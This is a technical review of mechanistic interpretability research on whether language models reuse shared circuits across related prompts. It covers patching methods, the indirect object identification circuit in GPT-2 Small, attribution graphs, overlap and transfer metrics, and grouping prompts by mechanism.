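# Shared and Composable Reasoning Circuits in Language Models

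## What a circuit is and how one is found

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. One open question is whether a language model runs the same internal procedure when it answers two similar questions. A model that correctly completes "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" might have a single way of looking up capitals, or it might have two unrelated associations that each produce a city name. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, because the model would produce "Paris" and "Rome" either way.

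Researchers study such procedures as circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for a given behaviour. If related questions share a circuit, what researchers learn about one question probably holds for the others. A model might also answer harder questions by feeding the result of one circuit into another. There is much less reason to expect either if every question has its own circuit.

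### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector at the last position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

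The vector at each position works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it through attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position so far. Where the two match well, the head assigns a high attention weight and copies some of that position's content, the value, into the stream at the current position. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector back in proportion to that number.

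Every component adds its output to the same running total, so any later component can read what an earlier one wrote. The model can therefore be drawn as a computation graph, in which the nodes are components and an edge connects two components when the output of one feeds the input of the other. Even a small model has a large graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers of 12 heads. A circuit is a small part of this graph that still connects the input to the logits.

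### Components, neurons and features

Anyone drawing the graph has to choose how finely to divide the model. The coarsest common choice is whole components, meaning attention heads and entire MLP blocks. GPT-2 Small has only 156 of them, which keeps the search manageable. However, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that such large components play many unrelated roles across different texts. Two circuits can therefore contain the same head even though it does something different in each.

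Neurons are a finer unit, but many of them also respond to unrelated inputs, which researchers call polysemanticity. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron carries fragments of several. This view led much of the field to work with features, learned directions in a model's activity that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept. Researchers find features by training a second network to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which may be active at once.

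Researchers again disagree about whether to use neurons or features. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that in language models, neurons give as sparse a description as learned features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects among alternative MLP blocks for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

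It is less clear how far this extends to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) fixed the rise in error at 2.9% for 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Even a neuron with a single clear role can be active in unrelated contexts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron is involved in both facts because both answers include "John."

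### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit, a researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that keeps the form but removes the information the answer depends on. For example, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. The researcher also needs a numerical measure of the behaviour, which here is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

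The next step is patching. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one part's activity with its activity on the corrupted prompt, then lets the rest of the model respond to the change. If the logit difference falls sharply, that part carried information needed for the answer. Some studies patch in the other direction, putting clean activity into the corrupted run and measuring how much of the logit difference returns. Both methods give causal evidence, since the researcher changes one thing and observes the effect. The drawback is that patching requires a separate run for every part on every prompt.

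The usual shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects together from the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes when a part's output changes slightly. Let *a* be a part's output on one prompt, δ the difference between its outputs on the two prompts, and *M* the metric. Patching measures *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*). Attribution patching estimates this difference by multiplying the gradient of *M* at *a* by δ, and the product is the part's attribution score. The version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, however many edges there are.

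The estimate is exact only where the metric changes linearly with the part's output. Suppose the output is a single number and the metric is its square. Patching the output from 1 to 3 raises the metric from 1 to 9, a true effect of 8. Attribution patching multiplies the metric's slope at 1, which is 2, by the change in output, which is also 2, and so estimates an effect of 4. If the output had started at 0, where the slope is 0, the estimate would have been 0 whatever the true effect.

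Hanna and colleagues introduced a remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over points between the two prompts. In the toy case, the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, and 4 × 2 gives the correct value of 8. In a real model, the method blends the token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in several steps (five in their experiments) and averages the gradients from each step.

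*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that most of the error arises in the rest of the network as it reacts to the change, and very little comes from curvature at the patched part itself. The paper's correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* describes how the slope changes. For the squared number, this term is 4, exactly the missing amount. When the term is about as large as the first estimate, as it is here, the original score may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. A multi-step version of the correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

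The researcher then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the parts with the highest absolute values. The ranking uses absolute values because some parts push against the right answer and still belong to the mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) observes that averaging treats every prompt as an instance of one computation, and the procedure returns a single circuit whether or not that is true. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists other search methods, including ACDC, which removes, step by step, the edges with the smallest measured effects, and methods that learn a mask over the whole graph.

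### Testing the circuit

A list of high-scoring parts is still only a candidate. To test it, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures what remains of the behaviour:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m(full) is the metric for the intact model, m(C) is the metric with only the circuit running normally, and m(empty) is the metric with every part ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the intact model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.3 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference lost to full ablation. The score can be above 1 if the circuit does better than the intact model, or below 0 if it does worse than the fully ablated one.

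A faithfulness score of 0.85 means little unless the reader knows which ablation method was used. Setting outputs to zero is simple, but it can push later parts of the model outside their normal range, so the model fails for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead replaced outputs with their averages over similar sentences, and Hanna and colleagues used activity from the corrupted prompt. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several checks side by side because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

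Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that held 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the behaviour. Across six simple tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. But on the Mary and John task, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG, which approximate patching, levelled off at 0.6. This approach has nonetheless become common on somewhat larger models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies EAP-IG to models of three to four billion parameters and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

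### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The Mary and John task is called indirect object identification (IOI). John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. A simple rule that solves the task is to collect the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that together carry out something close to this rule.

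They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which changes a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen later part of the model. They could then identify the heads that write the answer, the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input. The circuit's steps are as follows, in the order the model computes them.

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write the signal that this name has occurred before, including where. Induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. They rely on previous-token heads, which mark the word after the first "John" as having followed that name.
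2. Inhibition heads (S-inhibition heads in the paper, with S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the duplicate signal and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads. This lowers the name-movers' attention to "John".
3. Name-mover heads also act at the last word. With "John" suppressed they attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

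Each of these roles has its own evidence. To check that name-movers copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights and counted how often the same name was among the top five tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three name-movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals in the inhibition heads' output, the repeated name's identity and its position, and found that position had the greater effect, so much of the circuit's work is passing along a position in the sentence.

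The circuit also includes two other classes of heads. Negative name-movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name-movers take over the copying when the name-movers are knocked out. The researchers found them by accident when they knocked out all the name-movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

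With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. (This is a plain ratio, without subtracting m(empty).) The circuit suggests that the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, so a sentence that repeats both names should cause more errors. On such sentences, the model did rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences.

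The circuit did less well on a stricter test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. They stayed similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The circuit was therefore missing something that the model can use. The analysis also left the MLP blocks running throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

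The IOI circuit is best read as a historical starting point. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, while today's largest models have trillions. The sentences used to study the circuit all came from 15 templates. Later studies found that the circuit varies between prompts and that a different task reuses many of its heads.

### Attribution graphs

The IOI study used whole attention heads as its units and averaged over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that instead traces features on one prompt at a time. It produces an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others leading to a particular output token.

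The method starts by training a network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks from sparsely active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Swapping these features in for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which is easier to interpret but imperfectly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model had the same top next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

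To study one prompt, the researchers close that gap by freezing the attention weights at the values the original model computed and adding, at each layer and position, whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The output then matches the original model's exactly. The added corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. Freezing the attention also makes the influence of one feature on another linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input. Pruning then cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

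On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming any sport, and the other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by suppressing features in that model. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel. Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers downstream.

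Freezing attention seriously limits these graphs because they can't show why the model attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended there. A graph of the IOI circuit would have the same gap, since the circuit's inhibition heads work by changing where the name-mover heads attend. In July 2025, a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, presented a method that adds attention patterns to the graphs.

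Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, they made up almost all of the graph at the scrambled words, so the refusal could not be traced to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when a feature's suppression determines the answer. And the transcoder may produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's.

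Another weakness of transcoders is that they tend to split a concept into many narrow features, and larger transcoders split it more. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They usually handle such cases by grouping related features by hand, so whether two prompts appear to share a circuit can depend on how someone grouped the features.

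## What it means for two questions to use the same circuit

A language model applies all of its weights, unchanged, to every prompt, so it can't literally build a new circuit for each question. If two questions have different circuits, either different parts of the model affect the two answers, or the same parts affect both but carry different content.

Circuits are hard to read directly from a model's weights, although the weights are fixed and such a description would hold in every context. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows why. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as direct connections between readable units, such as input tokens, features and output tokens. This took about 331 million connection weights. The model can't set each one independently because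 they all pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so some are side effects of others. The researchers call these interference weights. For example, the largest direct weight from the input token "IN" favours the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN", other paths outweigh this connection and the model correctly predicts "E".

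A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Ranking the weights by their effect on the output worked better, and removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, tens of percent of the weights improved the model's predictions by a statistically clear margin, which would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

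A description of what the model does on a single prompt avoids most of this, because it can leave out connections that had no effect on that prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give this as their main reason for studying attribution graphs. But each graph explains only one example, so to find out whether two prompts share a circuit, researchers have to compare the two graphs and decide what counts as a match.

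### Four levels of sameness

The weakest requirement is that the same parts matter to both answers, even if those parts are connected differently. For example, attention heads A and B and an MLP block M might all matter to "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is". On the capital question, A could feed B and B feed M, while on the currency question, A and B each feed M separately.

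A stricter requirement is that the connections match too. Suppose A feeds B on both questions. On the first, A writes which country the question is about. On the second, it writes only where in the sentence the country's name is, and B uses this to find the name. The connection is the same, but the signal is different. (The inhibition heads in the IOI circuit write both kinds of signal, a name's identity and its position.)

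Matching signals must carry the same kind of content, but not necessarily the same value. A head that writes "France" on one prompt and "Italy" on another is still passing on the country. Even when the signals match, the model may use different procedures to process them. Suppose A and B send two numbers to M on both "3 + 4 =" and "38 + 47 =", and M writes the sum. Inside M, one set of neurons might retrieve a memorised answer to 3 + 4, while another set adds 8 and 7, carries the one and adds the tens.

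The strictest level requires the same procedure, meaning that each part also plays the same role on both questions. Changing an intermediate result should then have the same effect on both answers. The two sums fail this test because only the second has a carry to change.

Whether the sums use the same circuit also depends on the units we compare. They match when we compare components, but when we compare neurons they fail even at the weakest level. Conversely, a model might have two copies of the same lookup procedure, one for European capitals and one for Asian capitals, with no parts in common.

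The difference between matching components and matching connections matters in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that most circuit studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, even those the search rejected. In the paper's experiments, circuits tested this way appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate than when tested with only the selected connections.

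### Overlap and its baselines

The Jaccard index is the usual measure of overlap in parts and connections. Suppose a model has 100 parts, and the circuits for capitals and currencies have 10 parts each and share 7. Together they contain 13 different parts, so the index is 7/13, or 0.54. Two random sets of 10 would share about 1 part (10 × 10 / 100), for an index of about 0.05, so the circuits overlap far more than they would by chance.

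The same score can mean much less for larger circuits, because random sets overlap more as they grow.

| Parts in each circuit, out of 100 | Parts shared by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 49 | 0.54 |

Two circuits of 70 parts would score 0.54 even with randomly chosen parts. Unequal sizes can make the index misleadingly low. It is only 0.25 when a circuit of 10 parts lies entirely inside a circuit of 40.

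Two circuits can also overlap more than a random draw predicts even when their questions are unrelated. The draw treats every part as equally likely to appear, but some parts matter to almost any text. Suppose the capitals circuit also shares 6 of its 10 parts with a circuit for closing brackets in computer code. Most of the 7 parts it shares with the currency circuit are then probably general-purpose. Comparing against an unrelated task in this way tests whether two circuits overlap because their questions are related.

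Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared circuits in models trained to have mostly zero weights. As the models became sparser, circuits for differently worded versions of one coding task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, to a comparable extent. The sparser models may have been using each part for more purposes rather than merging the circuits for the reworded versions.

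Researchers also need to know how high the overlap could be, because two searches on the same task rarely find identical circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random resamples of the prompts for each of three standard tasks and searched for a circuit in each one. Across GPT-2 Small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average overlap between edge sets was 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure exceeds 0.8. If repeated searches on capitals had an average overlap of 0.56, an overlap of 0.54 between capitals and currencies would be about as high as anyone could expect.

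Part of this instability comes from the search method. EAP-IG multiplies a part's average slope by its total change between the two prompts, as if the part changed at a steady rate. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change over that step. Their circuits overlapped at least as much across samples as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

Pairwise overlap can also hide parts that appear in every circuit. For example, 100 prompts might each have a circuit of 10 parts, with three parts common to all the circuits and seven unique to each prompt. Any two circuits would then have a Jaccard index of 3/17, or about 0.18, which looks like weak agreement. Measuring consistency, by counting how many circuits contain each part, would reveal the three shared parts.

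### Transfer and interchange

Overlap compares lists of parts without asking whether one circuit can do the other's job. Transfer does ask this. Rai and colleagues define it through a shortfall in faithfulness:

shortfall from *i* to *j* = *f*(*C*ⱼ, *D*ⱼ) − *f*(*C*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ)

Here *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ are the circuits found on two sets of prompts, *D*ⱼ is a held-out test set of the second kind, and *f* is faithfulness. *C*ᵢ fails to transfer if its faithfulness on *D*ⱼ is lower than that of *C*ⱼ by more than the noise, estimated by resampling the test prompts. For example, if the currency circuit scores 0.90 on currency questions, the capitals circuit scores 0.84 on them and the noise is 0.08, then the capitals circuit transfers because the difference of 0.06 is smaller than the noise.

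Transfer may work in only one direction, or in neither. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on arithmetic prompts scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, because it contained edges from both separate circuits. A circuit that is faithful on two kinds of question may therefore contain two separate mechanisms.

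Edge overlap is a poor predictor of transfer. Across 136 pairs of prompt sets, each pair drawn from a single task, the median overlap was 0.54 where transfer worked in both directions, 0.55 where it worked in only one direction, and 0.45 where it worked in neither. All three medians are far above the roughly 0.03 expected from random circuits of the same size (5% of the model's edges).

Faithfulness concerns only the output, so even transfer in both directions doesn't show that the procedure is the same. To test that, researchers swap intermediate results between questions. Suppose the hypothesis is that head A passes on the country in both capital and currency questions. A researcher takes A's output on "The currency of Japan is" and patches it into the model's run on "The capital of France is". If A plays the same role in both, the model should now answer "Tokyo". The share of such swaps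 that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Swaps can also show that a shared part carries nothing specific to the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered to multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also mattered on reworded and entirely new questions, so by the usual tests they looked like a shared circuit for capitals. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly constant across questions. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country.

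### Several circuits for one behaviour

Low overlap may not be good evidence of different mechanisms, because networks small enough to check exhaustively can have more than one possible circuit for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of all the possible circuits in the network, 85 reproduced the function perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations of which logical operation each neuron performed. Even under the strictest test, two different algorithms both reached a perfect interchange score in the same network.

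Larger networks had more valid explanations, but networks that learned more functions at once, up to four, had fewer. Language models are much larger and learn far more, so we can't infer from the toy result how many circuits they contain.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 Small for alternative circuits by penalising edges already used by an earlier one. They found two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 0.04. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the overlap is roughly twice chance but still tiny. Across 20 runs, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 edges without the penalty.

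Appearing in all 20 runs is a demanding standard, however. An edge with an independent 80% chance of being selected in each run would appear in all 20 only about 1% of the time. The eleven edges left after repeated intersection still gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three aren't essential, because the search found good circuits without them when it handled the task's two word orders separately. The search also picks from an enormous number of candidates, so it may find a circuit that can do the task with everything else switched off but isn't the one the intact model relies on.

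Yavuz found a similar redundancy among individual neurons in a small pilot study of three models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching in the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is made them prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this and similar questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was much more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, so some of the apparent redundancy may simply reflect answers that were easy to change.

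*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence that different-looking circuits can share a mechanism. It uses a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. The paper varies only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracts 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activity was also interchangeable between rare and common tokens.

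These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, and these transformers used different components for each rule. The same tests detected that difference. The finding concerns connections between components, and the study did not look for specialisation among the features inside them.

A shared core also appears at the level of features. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs in Gemma-2-2B to explain how a concept becomes detectable inside the model, instead of how the model chooses its next token. Their method, concept-targeted attribution, explains the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activity. They used 100 prompts each for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The graphs varied from prompt to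 prompt at the edges, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

A weakness of this random baseline is that the researchers chose the core features for being informative across prompts, while most random features are rarely active at all. Some of the core may also reflect what the prompts have in common besides the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues suspect it detects that the text is a film review, not whether the reviewer liked the film.

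## Whether one circuit covers every wording of a task

Most circuit studies collect several hundred prompts for one task and report a single circuit for all of them. The circuit explains the task only if the model handles every prompt the same way, and the standard search doesn't check this.

Early evidence suggested that one circuit could cover different wordings of a task. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small on prompts that repeat both names, where the rule "output the name that occurs only once" gives no answer. The circuit still worked, and the model reused all of the circuit's parts, adding only some input connections. But this was one task in one small model, and results from later studies with more tasks and finer measurements are more mixed.

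### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues began with prompts that clearly need more than one mechanism, drawn from four tasks: IOI, addition ("10 + 50 ="), sequence completion and entity binding. In sequence completion, a repeating list of names breaks off and the model has to supply the next name. In entity binding, the prompt lists several objects and the box each is in, and the model has to name the object in a given box. For each pair of tasks, they searched for a circuit on each task alone and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5% of the model's edges each time.

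In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and entity binding scored well on both tasks, even though each task's own circuit was useless on the other. This was typical of the ten mixtures tested across three models. Every mixed circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When the researchers tested each single-task circuit on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. In GPT-2 Small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than ablating the whole model. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks, about the same as each task's own circuit scored on that task.

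The mixture doesn't have to be even. When IOI prompts made up only 30% of the GPT-2 mixture, the circuit reached 88% of the score of a dedicated IOI circuit, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit's score.

The search produced one circuit for two unrelated tasks by joining their separate circuits, without finding a common mechanism. Of the edges in the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Across all the mixtures, at least 88% of the edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits.

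The pattern appeared in seven of nine mixtures with EAP, the cruder form of the search. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit largely left out entity binding, scoring 0.08 on it and 0.71 on addition. A slower search that ablates each edge directly gave the same pattern as the main method, but it was practical only in GPT-2 Small.

A circuit found for a single task may also combine several mechanisms and still pass the usual test if the researcher pooled many sentence templates and the model handles some of them differently.

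### Transfer between variants of one task

Testing ordinary tasks for this kind of mixture is harder, because nobody knows in advance which prompts use which mechanism. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Each variant keeps the rule that connects the question to the answer but changes one aspect of the prompt. Some change its complexity, such as the number of names or boxes. Others change the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, or the vocabulary, such as replacing names with labels like "Person X".

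The researchers used 600 prompts from each variant to find a circuit for it. They then tested whether each circuit transferred, within the noise, to 200 held-out prompts from every other variant that differed in the same respect. This gave 136 pairs of variants across the three models.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
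| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. However, 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Every sequence completion pair transferred in both directions in all three models.

Some of the largest failures came from changing which box the question asks about in prompts that list eight boxes. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's eighth-box circuit scored 0.93, while its first-box circuit scored only 0.27. On first-box questions, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22, well above the first-box circuit's 0.80. (The paper's text gives this last score as 0.93, but its full results give 0.80.)

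The circuit changed gradually from the first box to the eighth. Edge overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 between neighbouring positions and fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth. Rai and colleagues note that earlier work had found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where circuit studies had identified one. A model that relies on those mechanisms to different degrees at different positions would produce a gradual change like this.

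One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. One circuit may contain the other. In Llama, the circuit for IOI prompts with three names scored 0.98 on prompts with two names, but the two-name circuit scored 0.57 on prompts with three. Handling a third name probably requires parts beyond those that handle two. Rai and colleagues also allow that the variants may use distinct mechanisms that overlap enough for one circuit to work on the other's prompts.

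A one-way result can also come from how well the search found each circuit. In an IOI prompt where John gives Mary the drink, the sentence may begin "When Mary and John", with the indirect object first, or "When John and Mary", with it second. In Llama, the circuit found on prompts with the indirect object first scored 0.85 on both orders. The pair still counts as one-way because the circuit found on the other order scored 0.99 on that order. Since the first circuit does equally well on both orders, this result is weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms.

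The test also counts very small gaps when noise is low. No addition circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, but the noise was only 0.01 to 0.03, so two of the five addition pairs count as one-way. The figure of 86 includes both large failures, such as the one between the first and eighth boxes, and differences too small to matter in practice.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Four are IOI pairs. Three of these, one in each model, compare prompts that use names with prompts that use letters instead. The fourth, in Llama, compares prompts that have three names with prompts that have an extra sentence in the middle. The other three pairs each compare the eighth position in entity binding with an earlier one.

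Even these circuits have much in common. In Llama, the name circuit scored 0.78 on letters, compared with 0.92 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.79 on names, compared with 0.90 for the name circuit. By contrast, circuits for different tasks often did no better on each other's prompts than an empty circuit. The seven pairs also had an edge overlap of 0.30 to 0.48, which is far above chance but below the 0.58 found for two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts. These results are consistent with a model that uses a common set of parts for all variants and adds a few different ones for each.

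### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and then searching for a circuit in each group. For every prompt, they compute an attribution score for each edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. They compress each prompt's set to 20 numbers, then group prompts with similar numbers using a standard clustering algorithm. If two groups rely on different mechanisms, each group's circuit should be faithful on its own prompts but not on the other group's.

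The algorithm worked well on prompts from different tasks. On a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 Small, it produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also separated the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split.

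It's less clear that the groups correspond to mechanisms. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, but the same was true of random groups in two pairs. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method did not consistently beat random groups. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants in each of these sets, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know. For now, the method is more useful for suggesting large differences to investigate than for ruling out small ones.

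### Tracing signals on single prompts

Comparing the edges in two prompts' circuits can't show whether a shared edge carries different content on each prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that traces this content on one prompt at a time. It explains why each attention head attended to a particular token, which attribution graphs with frozen attention don't explain.

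The method starts from the score that a head computes before deciding how much to attend from position *d* to position *s*. Once ACC++ has adjusted for details such as position encoding, this score depends only on the two residual stream vectors, **x**_d and **x**_s, and on a fixed matrix built from the head's weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate terms:

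score(*d*, *s*) = Σₖ (**x**_d · **u**ₖ) σₖ (**v**ₖ · **x**_s)

Each term *k* pairs a direction **u**ₖ at the attending position with a direction **v**ₖ at the attended one, and σₖ weights the match. Suppose an earlier head writes 2 units along **u**₁ at the word "to", the vector at "Mary" has 1 unit along **v**₁, and σ₁ is 3. That head adds 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the score for attending to "Mary". Franco and colleagues define a signal as one component's output along one such direction.

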